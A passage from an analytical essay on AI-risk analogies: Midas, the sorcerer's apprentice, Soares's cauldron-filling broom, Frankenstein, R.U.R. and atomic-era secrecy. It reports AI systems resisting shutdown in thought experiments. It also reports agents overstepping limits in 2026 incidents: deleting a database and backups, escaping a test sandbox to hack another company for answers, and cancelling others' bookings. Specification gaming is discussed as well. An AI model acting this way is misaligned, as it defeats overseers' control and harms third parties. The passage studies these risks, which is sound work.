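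A wish for £200 does not require anyone's death, since repayment of a forgotten debt or a small legacy would have satisfied it just as literally. A machine that left the son out of its calculations would have no reason either to spare him or to prefer his death. The cruelty comes from the holy man's purpose, so the story is a poor model of a misspecified objective, though people often use it as one.

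### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener brought several of these tales into the debate about computers in his 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He attacked the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. His main evidence was a program that played checkers and learned from its games. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

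Wiener illustrated his warning about speed with the apprentice. He used the fable accurately, saying that the boy might have drowned while he looked for the right charm in his master's books. Wiener made a separate point with an imagined bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener's other point was about purposes. He thought that many tales, including the apprentice's, assume that magic is "literal-minded", and he retold "The Monkey's Paw" as an example. He also mentioned the fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* who frees a genie, which is a strange choice because, by Wiener's own account, the genie has vowed to destroy the fisherman and so is malicious rather than literal-minded. His best example was about machines rather than magic. He expected the military to use war games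 to train machines for nuclear war, since real experience would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning such a game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points by sacrificing the country's survival.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". This is a good answer to anyone who expects computers to rebel, but it does not address the bottle factory. A machine without a will can still derive a disastrous subsidiary aim from an instruction, as in the factory, where every unsold bottle follows correctly from what the owner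 asked for.

Samuel never changed his mind about Wiener's warning. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had been far calmer, describing the dangers of machines as "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel preferred this earlier view, accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and judged his fears "largely unjustified". That was a reasonable verdict on the computers of 1981, but Wiener's warning was mainly about machines that learn from experience, as the checkers program had, and few computers did so then.

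Journalists mixed the two kinds of danger. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), published in *Fortune*, cited both the apprentice "who almost drowned his world" and Frankenstein's monster as examples of the fear that man-made devices might destroy their makers.

### Russell's King Midas problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, connected King Midas to Wiener's article, which does not mention the king. A slide in Russell (2019), *Provably Beneficial AI*, puts Midas beside Wiener's advice to be quite sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one people really desire. The slide omits the other half of Wiener's sentence, which limits the advice to machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that people cannot effectively interfere once it has started. This condition matters because a wrong purpose does much less harm if someone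 can correct it in time, as Midas could.

Russell (2014) states the argument more exactly in *Of myths and moonshine*. If a system can affect *n* features of the world but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the remaining features to extreme values. This happens when changing them helps, even slightly, with the ones that count. If people care about a feature that the objective leaves out, the result may be terrible. In an example from the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem*, a robot's owner asks for a high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat. The robot cooks the cat, because its objective gives the cat no value except as food.

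Russell calls this "essentially the old story" of the genie, the apprentice and Midas. It roughly matches the story of Midas, but not the apprentice's, because the apprentice's master gave similar orders safely. The argument depends on the assumptions that machines optimise hard and that the objective they optimise is fixed and incomplete, so it does not need any of these stories.

His remedy is to drop the second assumption. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. If the owner of such a machine reaches for the off switch, that suggests it was about to do something harmful, so it has no reason to resist and may have a reason to cooperate. If such a machine had granted Midas's wish, it would have treated his horror at his first golden meal as evidence about what he wanted. Russell also expects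 machines with fixed objectives to act in advance to prevent interference. Nothing like this happens in Ovid, where Bacchus cancels the wish as soon as Midas asks.

Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, an extract from the book *God AI*, applies the phrase to users' badly thought-out prompts, whereas Russell meant the objective that designers build into a machine. A prompt goes to a system that training has already shaped, and which may well ask the user to clarify.

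### Why Soares's broom never stops

Nate Soares makes the most detailed use of the apprentice story. In 2017 he headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to give advanced AI the right goals. He told Nautilus, in *Scary AI Is More Fantasia Than Terminator*, that Disney's film illustrated AI going wrong much better than the *Terminator* films did. In a talk at Google, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, he treated the broom as a computer program that Mickey has written.

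The program scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The broom considers the actions open to it, predicts how each would turn out and picks one with a high expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the chance that the cauldron is full, then

expected score = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

So maximising the score means maximising the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose that probability is 99% after the broom has poured some water. The broom can't be certain, because the cauldron may have a leak, or "full" may mean slightly above the brim. If another bucket raises the probability from 0.99 to 0.999, the expected score rises by 0.009. The next bucket might raise it to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, and spilled water doesn't lower the score, so the broom always has a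 reason to keep pouring. Eliezer Yudkowsky's slides for *AI Alignment*, an earlier talk on which Soares based this one, also give a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron a higher score than a 99.9% chance.

This is surprising because the goal looks modest. Mickey did not offer a point for every bucket, and no amount of water can earn more than 1. The trouble comes from maximising a probability with no penalties to weigh against it. Soares lists some of what Mickey left out, including −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 if someone dies. With the −10 included, the bucket that gained 0.009 is worth pouring only if it raises the chance of a flood by less than 0.0009. Even a penalty of 0.001 per bucket would make the broom stop at 0.999, because the next bucket would gain less than the penalty.

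These repairs work for buckets and floods, which are familiar from the film. A more capable machine might find a way to make a full cauldron more likely that nobody had thought to penalize. In his slides, Yudkowsky considers subtracting a general penalty for the machine's impact on the world, but someone would then have to specify how to calculate impact.

The argument also covers Mickey's attempt to stop the broom with an axe. A broom that has been stopped cannot fill the cauldron, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it. The obvious solution is to add a suspend button and give the broom a full point for being suspended while the button is on. But then the broom has a reason to get the button pressed, or to keep people away from it, depending on whether suspension or filling the cauldron is the easier way to score. The designer can remove this preference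 by giving both outcomes the same score. For example, if the best available plan for filling the cauldron has an expected score of 0.999, the designer lowers the score for suspension from 1 to 0.999. The broom then leaves the button alone, but it also behaves as though nobody will ever press it, and would accept a software update that deleted the button as useless code. Soares wanted a machine that people could switch off, that would not try to influence the decision, and that would help to keep the switch working. In 2017 no known method achieved all three.

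None of this is in Lucian or Goethe. Their servants carry water because one spell makes them, and they continue until another spell stops them. They don't estimate whether the jar is full or try to become slightly more certain that it is. The axe fails because of how the magic works, not because the broom has planned for it. The broom stops as soon as the master speaks, whereas Soares's broom might have locked him out of the house. The apprentice needed to learn one more word, but knowing that word would not help Mickey with a program that had a reason to stop him from saying it. The old story is therefore more reassuring than the argument that borrows it, and the argument has to rely on the calculation instead.

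### Machines that know what people mean

The calculation describes a machine with an explicit score and a strong drive to maximise it. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, not from a rule like "1 if full", and then from examples and feedback showing which responses people want. As a result, they usually understand what a request means. The claim in an older 80,000 Hours podcast episode description that AI "lacks common sense, and simply does whatever we've asked it to" is wrong as a general description of current systems.

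Matthew Barnett, the critic of AI analogies, thinks GPT-4's behavior should change people's minds about the fables. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he observes that GPT-4 generally did what users intended rather than what they literally said, and could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. He did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron. Designers would no longer have to write down everything they care about, as Soares's list seemed to require, because they could ask a model to judge the outcome.

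Soares's colleagues reply that understanding was never the hard part. In their phrase, the genie knows but doesn't care. Soares had already said in the 2017 talk that a machine might learn a great deal about human concepts without its objective changing. Human beings are the usual example. Natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children, but people who learn this don't stop using contraception. Likewise, a model could know exactly what its user meant and still act on a different goal it picked up in training.

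Barnett's first answer is that the institute used to present both specifying the right objective and getting a machine to pursue it as hard problems. The text of the talk supports this, since it calls getting the specified objectives right "the serious question", and the cauldron mostly illustrates that problem. The second answer, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, is that a model which predicts human morality without caring about it is possible, but less plausible than one whose good behaviour carries over naturally from its training.

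Barnett seems right that language models have made the first problem much easier, and that the broom's failure to grasp what people want is an outdated picture of AI. On the second problem, sensible answers to ethical questions are weak evidence that a model cares, because a model that only predicted the right answers would give them too. A system's behavior when a forbidden shortcut would finish the job is better evidence.

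*AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes three such cases from 2026, in each of which an AI agent completed its task in a way its controllers had not intended. In April, an agent ran into a problem during a routine task at a company and deleted the company's database and all the backups. In July, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test inside an isolated system, and the model escaped onto the internet and broke into another company to steal the answers. An August report described an agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

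Three cases that made the news because they went wrong can't show how common this is. Estimating that requires measured rates of specification gaming, in which a system scores well on a task's stated measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The cases don't establish motive either, since an agent may delete a database through carelessness. But it is hard to believe that a model able to break into another company could not have worked out that its testers wanted it to solve the test, so at least in that case, knowing what people meant was apparently not enough to make the model do it. The gym booking illustrates Russell's argument better than the Midas story does, because the request left out the other members and they were the ones who lost out.

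## Is Frankenstein a story about a creation that turns on its maker?

Unlike the broom and the pestle, the creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818) has wishes of his own, and he does turn on his maker. The usual summary is true, but it leaves out how people treat him first. Victor Frankenstein runs away from the creature within minutes of bringing him to life. The first murder comes more than a year later, after strangers have stoned, beaten and shot the creature.

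### The novel behind the films

Victor, a student from Geneva, spends nearly two years building a man from parts collected in charnel houses, dissecting rooms and slaughterhouses. He makes the creature about eight feet tall because small parts slow the work down, and he imagines a new species blessing him as its creator. When the creature opens his eyes, Victor finds him hideous and rushes out of the room. Later that night the creature comes to Victor's bedside, makes inarticulate sounds and stretches out a hand, and Victor flees the house. The next day Victor finds his rooms empty and claps his hands for joy. He doesn't look for the creature or warn anyone.

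At first the creature cannot speak or make sense of what he sees and hears. Villagers drive him off with stones, so he hides in a hovel beside a cottage and watches the family inside through a crack. From them he learns to speak and read, and he secretly brings them firewood. He finally introduces himself to the blind father, but the son, Felix, beats him, and the family leaves. He pulls a drowning girl out of a river, and the man with her shoots him. The creature then kills Victor's little brother and plants evidence on a servant, Justine. Victor is sure that Justine is innocent, but he says nothing about the creature, and the court executes her.

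When the two meet in the Alps, the creature argues his case at length and eloquently. He asks Victor to make him a female companion and promises to live with her far from people. Victor agrees, then destroys her before finishing her. In revenge, the creature kills Victor's friend Clerval and Victor's bride, Elizabeth. Victor pursues him to the Arctic and dies aboard the explorer Robert Walton's ship. The creature grieves over the body and leaves, saying that he will burn himself to death.

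### How the creature lost his voice

The mute monster came from the theatre. Richard Brinsley Peake's melodrama *Presumption; or, the Fate of Frankenstein* opened in London in July 1823 and ran for thirty-seven performances that season. The literary scholar Grande describes how it turned Shelley's "supremely eloquent Creature" into a monster without speech, more than a century before Boris Karloff played him on screen. T. P. Cooke played the monster with light blue skin and conveyed everything by gesture. In one scene he tried to catch musical notes out of the air, which made him more than a simple brute, but he could not tell anyone why he was angry.

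The play also changed the charge against Frankenstein. According to Chemers, his crime in the plays and films, including *Presumption*, is that he presumes to play God. Romantic Circles' *the living monument of presumption* points out that nobody in the play says the word "presumption", so much of the change apparently came from Peake's title. Critics at the time disagreed about the moral. The *Theatrical Observer* saw a man trespassing on the work of the universal creator. The *Examiner* objected to calling the pursuit of attainable knowledge impious, and noted that the monster had been willing to work until people rejected his kindness.

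Shelley saw the play that summer and enjoyed the acting. When she revised the novel for the 1831 edition, she gave Victor a new phrase, "the living monument of presumption", which Romantic Circles takes as a response to Peake's title. She had already written the word "un-human" into a copy of the first edition to describe the creature's features. An annotator on the website Hypothesis takes the word as an early sign of the more monstrous creature of 1831.

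Shelley said of the 1831 edition that she had "changed no portion of the story". Mellor (1988), in *Revising Frankenstein*, calls this a "defensive lie". In the 1818 edition, Victor could have given up his research, cared for the creature or protected Elizabeth. In 1831 he blames destiny for nearly everything. Mellor observes that Elizabeth and Justine have become fatalists too, which suggests that the fatalism is not just Victor's self-deception. She connects the change with the deaths of Shelley's husband and two of her children. On Mellor's reading, Victor's only error in the 1831 edition is deciding to make a human being, not neglecting the creature. Victor even suggests that the creature had a monstrous soul from the start.

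For well over a century most reprints followed the 1831 text, so someone who thinks Victor's sin was to make a man at all may be remembering Shelley's own words. The claim that the book was never about this relies on the first edition.

James Whale's 1931 film, in which Karloff plays a monster who can only growl, adds another cause for the violence. Frankenstein's assistant drops the healthy brain he has come to steal and takes a criminal's instead. The film also shows the assistant tormenting the monster with fire, but the audience can blame the violence on the criminal's brain. Shelley's creature has no such defect, and he says he was "benevolent and good" until misery changed him.

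### What Victor did wrong

Even the 1818 text offers plenty of quotations to readers who see the novel as a warning against ambition. Victor tells Walton to learn from him "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge". He thinks no pursuit should weaken a person's affections, and that if people had followed this rule, America "would have been discovered more gradually" and the empires of Mexico and Peru would have survived. But Victor is inconsistent. When Walton's sailors, trapped in the ice, ask to go home if the ship gets free, he calls them cowards. As he dies, he advises Walton to avoid ambition, even in science, but then remarks that "another may succeed". Walton turns back only because the sailors, whose own lives are at stake, make him.

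The argument that Victor neglected his creature rests on his own admissions. "Do your duty towards me," the creature tells him in the Alps, and Victor feels for the first time that a creator has duties and that he ought to have made the creature happy before complaining of its wickedness. He still accepts this on his deathbed. In a 2012 essay quoted in The New Atlantis, the French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that Frankenstein's crime was to abandon the creature, and that people must care for their technologies as they do for their children. Feminist critics connect the neglect with the way Victor reproduces. In an essay on their reading, Mellor calls the novel a book about "what happens when a man tries to procreate without a woman".

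In 2014, two scholars at the University of New Mexico applied the neglect reading to research ethics. They imagined Victor submitting his plans to a review board, which would have made him consider his responsibilities to the creature and might have averted the tragedy. Physics World praises the idea as a teaching device but says it repeats the familiar error of treating the story as a tale about a creator and his creation. Much in the novel supports this objection. A review board could not have stopped the villagers from throwing stones at the creature, and Felix, who beats it, has never heard of Victor.

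In the third reading, society makes the monster. Percy Shelley, the author's husband, thought the direct moral of the book was "Treat a person ill, and he will become wicked." Liberties' *Monster of the Enlightenment* supports this reading by pointing to two trials that convict innocent people, and to how the creature learns about injustice by overhearing lessons on the history of empires. At the end, he asks Walton why he alone counts as a criminal when "all human kind sinned against me".

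The 1818 text fits a story of neglect and rejection better than one of overreach, because Victor's experiment works. He creates a healthy, clever and kindly being, and everything that goes wrong happens afterwards. Neither reading fully excuses the creature, since most of his victims had never harmed him. The creature does not excuse himself either, and tells Walton that "a frightful selfishness" drove him on and that he hates the hands that did the killing.

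### The unfinished companion

AI writers could most fairly cite a passage that popular versions of the story tend to leave out. Three years after making the creature, Victor is in a hut in the Orkney islands, with a female companion for it half built. He reflects that he knows no more about her dispositions than he did about the first creature's. The male has sworn to keep away from people, but she may "refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation". The two might hate each other, which could make him more dangerous. If they got on, they might have children, and "a race of devils" could make the survival of humanity "precarious and full of terror". Victor asks whether he has the right to endanger all later generations for his own peace, and tears her to pieces.

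Victor's reasoning applies to AI with little change. Developers cannot be sure what dispositions a new model will have, and one model's good behaviour does not guarantee its successor's. Software can copy itself far more easily than Victor's creatures could have had children, and the people who would bear the risk have no part in the decision. The scene is not evidence, because Shelley made it up, but she stated the argument clearly in 1818.

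It is harder to say whether the novel endorses Victor's fear. He never takes it back, and on Walton's ship he still says he was right to refuse to make the creature a companion. He says he owed the creature happiness but owed more to his fellow humans, because their claims "included a greater proportion of happiness or misery". The fear has some basis, since by the time he refuses, the creature has killed a child and let a servant die for it.

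There are also reasons to distrust Victor. He sees the creature grinning at the window and takes this for malice, just as he fled from a grin and an outstretched hand on the first night. He admits at the end that passion may still be misleading him. He could presumably have made a female who was unable to bear children, but this does not seem to occur to him. The creature responds to his refusal by killing Clerval and Elizabeth. Shelley never reveals what the two creatures would have done in the wilderness. Readers therefore see the harm the refusal caused but cannot know what good it did, and anyone who gives up a technology for fear of catastrophe is in the same position.

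### Golems and robots

The earliest known account of a disobedient, destructive golem in Prague appeared sixteen years after *Frankenstein*, which is evidence against Stephen Mihm's claim in the Taipei Times that such a golem from early nineteenth-century Prague "likely informed" the novel. Shelley might have come across Grimm's tale of the Polish golem, which was already in print. She and her friends were reading German ghost stories in French translation at Lake Geneva in 1816, when she began the book, but the two tales she describes in her 1831 introduction are about a faithless lover and a man whose kiss kills his descendants.

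The 1818 preface suggests a different source. It says that Erasmus Darwin, the physician and grandfather of Charles, and some German writers on physiology had thought the event at the centre of the story "not of impossible occurrence". Victor does speak of animating "lifeless clay", but Shelley had closer sources for that image. Her title page quotes Adam in Milton's *Paradise Lost* asking God whether he had requested to be moulded from clay, and in one Greek myth Prometheus created man. The golem may still have influenced her, but no evidence of this has turned up in either of her introductory texts, and nothing in the plot requires it.

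The creature has no allies and never tries to rule anyone. The organised revolt of manufactured workers comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, although the *New York Times* called it a "Czecho-Slovak Frankenstein". The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial people from a kind of living matter and sells them as cheap labour. The word "robot" comes from *robota*, Czech for forced labour. Human workers riot against the robots, governments arm them as soldiers, and people with no work stop having children. A woman who pities the robots asks a scientist at the firm to make them more human, and the changes he makes to some of them help bring on the revolt. In their manifesto, the robots call human beings their parasites. They spare only Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do.

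*R.U.R.* is thus a better source than *Frankenstein* for an argument about takeover, but it is also about labour and the market. When the robots are outside the house, the company's business manager says that demand decided how many robots the company made and that management only followed it. A writer who uses only the uprising leaves out the play's explanation of why nobody stopped production.

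The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov grew tired of such plots and coined the term "Frankenstein complex" to deride the fear that artificial beings will replace or destroy their makers. People who use the term as a neutral name for that fear have missed his point. Asimov expected engineers to put safeguards into robots, as they do into other dangerous products. His fictional robots obey three laws, the first of which forbids harming a human being, and many of his stories are about the odd results of obeying those laws. The label does not show that the fear is mistaken. Asimov's case depends on engineers being able to build in a rule that a robot cannot break, and nobody yet knows how to do that with a language model. His complaint also applies much more to the films and to Čapek than to Shelley.

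### If the fault lies in care

Luzzi (2026), in *AI's Frankenstein Moment*, an essay for TIME, argues that the 1818 novel can help people both understand AI and address it. A month earlier, the columnist Gary Franks made simpler use of the story in The Mining Journal's *Is Halloween a time for Frankenstein?* (2026). Franks replaces Victor with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, and compares the creature to AI agents that have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. The column misdates the book to 1810, but its omissions are a more serious problem. Franks tells how Victor fled and found the creature gone, then goes straight to the rogue agents. He leaves out the villagers who attack the creature, the family who reject him at their cottage, and Victor's broken promise to make him a companion. Without these events, the creature seems to turn bad simply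 because someone made him, and the story becomes a plain warning against building.

Other recent writers blame Victor's conduct after he made the creature. Patricca (2026) writes "We are Victor now" in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster* and traces everything that followed to the moment when Victor walked away. Guillermo del Toro, who directed a 2025 film of *Frankenstein*, wanted Victor's arrogance to resemble that of the "tech bros", who he thinks create things without considering the consequences. He said in an interview excerpt broadcast by WBUR (2025) that natural stupidity worried him more than artificial intelligence.

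If these writers are right, the novel supports duties for those who have built AI, such as watching how it behaves and answering for the damage it does, rather than a ban on building it. Victor's silence at Justine's trial then matters as much as his experiment, because he alone knew that something dangerous was loose. An advocate of compulsory AI incident reporting could cite that scene in support.

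The comparison is weaker as an account of why AI goes wrong. The Star's *Fight AI's Frankenstein fate* (2025) says that Victor's fault was refusing to raise the creature. Its example is a California lawyer whom a court fined $10,000 for a brief in which AI had invented 21 of the 23 cited cases. Someone should have checked the brief, but the chatbot did not invent the cases because it had been mistreated. In the novel, care means affection as well as supervision, and the creature kills because he is lonely and people reject him. No known AI incident has had that cause. OpenAI had not abandoned its model that broke into another company, but was testing it at the time.

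The neglect reading also makes the reassuring assumption that the creature was good at first and only needed a decent parent. AI developers cannot assume this about their models. They already work hard to shape how their models behave, and the dispute is over whether that work succeeds. People who doubt it will find more support in the scene in the Orkney hut, where Victor stops making a second creature because he cannot tell what she will be like. A maker who does not know how to fulfil a duty of care has a reason not to take it on. This supports the view that Victor should never have made the first creature, whether or not his research was impious.

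## Did the atomic scientists foresee, hide and race as the analogies say?

People who argue about AI take three lessons from the physicists who worked out how to release atomic energy: that experts dismiss a technology just before it arrives, that scientists can keep a dangerous discovery from an enemy, and that fear of an enemy leaves no choice but to build the technology. Unlike Victor Frankenstein, who can end his second experiment by destroying it because he works alone, the physicists had colleagues and rivals in several countries, many of which were soon at war.

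### Rutherford's moonshine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street, and the historian Richard Rhodes dates this to the day after Rutherford's remark. In a chain reaction, a neutron hits an atom and makes it release more neutrons, which then hit other atoms. Stuart Russell tells the story in *Of myths and moonshine* to show that a breakthrough may follow an authority's denial within hours.

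Rutherford's claim was narrower than the story suggests. The physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces the report in The Times, in which he was discussing "these processes", meaning experiments that fired protons at atoms. He said, correctly, that they might release more energy than the proton supplied, but that on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way. Nature's summary a few days later left out the method and called all such hopes "the merest moonshine", and Russell's quotation is close to Nature's wording. Europhysics News (2011) also judges the remark true of single reactions and says that only a chain reaction changes that.

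Rutherford may also have been hiding what he thought. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford knew neutrons might unlock the atom's energy, and that his denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared the release of this energy before people had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the remark was not a forecast. But this is hard to confirm, because Rutherford could have made the same public statements whether or not he believed them, and what he said about proton beams can be explained without a hidden motive.

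Szilard's idea was also less complete than the story implies. Katja Grace studied his career for MIRI to find out whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced its risk. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard claimed in his 1934 patent only that a chain reaction would follow if some nuclear process needed one neutron and produced more than one. Nobody knew of such a process. Szilard was not thinking of fission, the splitting of the nucleus, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938. He wanted to start his search with iridium, fifteen places away from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and thinks that physicists in 1934 had no good reason to believe him.

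Their doubts may even have been lucky. According to Physics World, Szilard was later glad he had not begun searching for the reaction in Britain, because the results might have helped Germany get the bomb first.

Not everyone dismissed the idea. Frederick Soddy, a pioneer of radioactivity, said in 1904 that whoever controlled the atom's energy could destroy the earth, though Tallarita notes that he did not think it likely. About two decades before Hiroshima, Winston Churchill, briefed by the physicist Frederick Lindemann, wondered in print whether a bomb the size of an orange could "blast a township at a stroke" (International Churchill Society, 2022). Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war.

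The story shows that a great scientist can confidently deny something that turns out to be possible, but not how often this happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed more generally in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that key technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive. A commenter on the discussion site MetaFilter replied that AI had the opposite record, having been ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive. Both were choosing from a long list of forecasts. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Whether readers distrust experts' denials or their predictions will therefore depend on whether they have Rutherford or Ball in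 mind.

Some experts greatly overestimated how hard the atomic bomb would be to build, and others greatly underestimated its cost. In 1939 Niels Bohr said that nobody could make a bomb without turning the United States into "one huge factory". Two years later, Britain's MAUD committee estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times as much. These figures come from *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), which the philosopher Toby Ord wrote as a guide for people developing AI and other powerful technologies.

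Russell's case does not depend on Rutherford. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he criticises a report that called superhuman robots probably impossible, but never mentions Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. He argues that the report gives no evidence, and that betting against human ingenuity does not protect us from catastrophe. A sceptic can answer that argument by explaining why a particular technology will fail, regardless of what Rutherford got wrong.

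### Joliot's refusal

Szilard's campaign for secrecy is the usual precedent for asking AI researchers to withhold dangerous results. In his 1976 article *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the campaign from letters, telegrams and interviews.

After the discovery of fission, Szilard needed to know whether a splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. In January 1939 he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

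On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, suggesting that physicists might have to stop publishing and promising to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot and his colleagues assumed that the idea had been dropped, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

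The number of neutrons was still unpublished, and Szilard kept trying. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories would share the results privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed, and Bohr went along despite his doubts. Fermi had already said he would accept a majority decision.

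Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and his team thought a bomb was many years off and industrial power would come first. If others published before them, they might lose the money to pursue it. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. A news agency made things worse by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had already found the neutrons that mattered, when that group had seen a different and harmless kind.

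On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction in principle. Scientists in Germany wrote to two government departments, and by the end of the month the German war office had a secret project. The paper also prompted official research in Britain and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Weart judges that the scheme came "within an inch of success".

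That may be too generous. Ord points out that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of hearing of fission, so German physicists could hardly have missed it for long. The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser observe in *We've Been Here Before* that the scheme was voluntary and nobody could enforce it. An agreement between AI companies to withhold results would have the same weakness, and the companies would have far more money at stake than Joliot did.

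### The graphite secret

Szilard's best-known success came a year later. A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon, in the form of graphite, absorbed neutrons, and found that it absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but Columbia's George Pegram took Szilard's side and Fermi gave way.

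In Germany, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen also measured graphite, and in January 1941 they wrongly reported that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project turned to heavy water, a rare form of water whose main source was one plant in Norway. The Germans captured the plant, but the Allies repeatedly sabotaged it. Weart says that publishing Fermi's figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

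People who retell this often drop the "conceivably". Ord found that Soviet physicists published an accurate result for graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. They might have missed Fermi's result too. The historian Mark Walker, who wrote the standard studies of the German project, considers Bothe's error less important. In his account, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the problem to impurities in the graphite, and army officials preferred heavy water because purifying enough graphite looked too expensive.

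The same caution applies to plutonium, an artificial element that can replace uranium in a bomb. In May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper describing how a reactor could make it. Weart thought the paper could have given the Germans an essential clue. But Ord dates the Germans' own discovery of the idea to July 1940, so the secrecy delayed them by weeks at most.

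Germany had larger problems. Half of the German nuclear physicists whom other scientists had cited before 1933 emigrated. The Nazis drove many of them out, and some later worked on the Allied bomb. Most German reactor experiments used layers of uranium, although a lattice of separate pieces works better. The Germans first tried a lattice in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. They also seem never to have considered the kind of uranium bomb that works, which relies on fast neutrons.

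MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's 72-page study, says that Szilard probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning that his efforts were worth making given what he could have known, even though Germany turned out to be far behind for unrelated reasons. The study also credits him with keeping many sensitive results out of print. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports Grace's overall finding as limited or ambiguous success. Szilard's campaign did have one lasting effect. By the summer of 1940, American physicists were screening one another's fission papers before publication, without government involvement, and that system grew into the official secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

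### What the Soviet spies got

Secrecy failed badly against the Soviet Union, an ally from 1941. In September of that year John Cairncross, a British civil servant, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD committee's report. Ord reckons that Soviet officials had it at about the same time as the American scientists, and perhaps sooner, because the head of the American programme had filed his copy away without showing the scientists. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, later gave the Soviets a detailed description of it. By one Soviet estimate, spies supplied 10,000 typed pages in total. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

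The Soviet Union also learned from what the United States withheld. Soviet physicists noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. In August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an official account of the project. It deleted a revealing sentence from the second release, but Soviet readers found the sentence by comparing the two versions line by line.

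Ord concludes that AI safety research has to happen alongside the rest of development. Some people have suggested that a leading company could build more powerful systems first and use its lead over rivals to work on safety just before the last step. Ord replies that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak in two months to two years.

Ord concedes that only the Soviet Union spied this well, and that it could recruit from communist circles in the West. But he suggests that newer commitments, such as a belief in open technology, might lead people to leak in a similar way. Theft is a greater worry with AI. Even with stolen bomb designs, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors and factories, and it did not test a bomb until 1949. Someone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, needs only the computers to run the model.

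### A race against a stalled project

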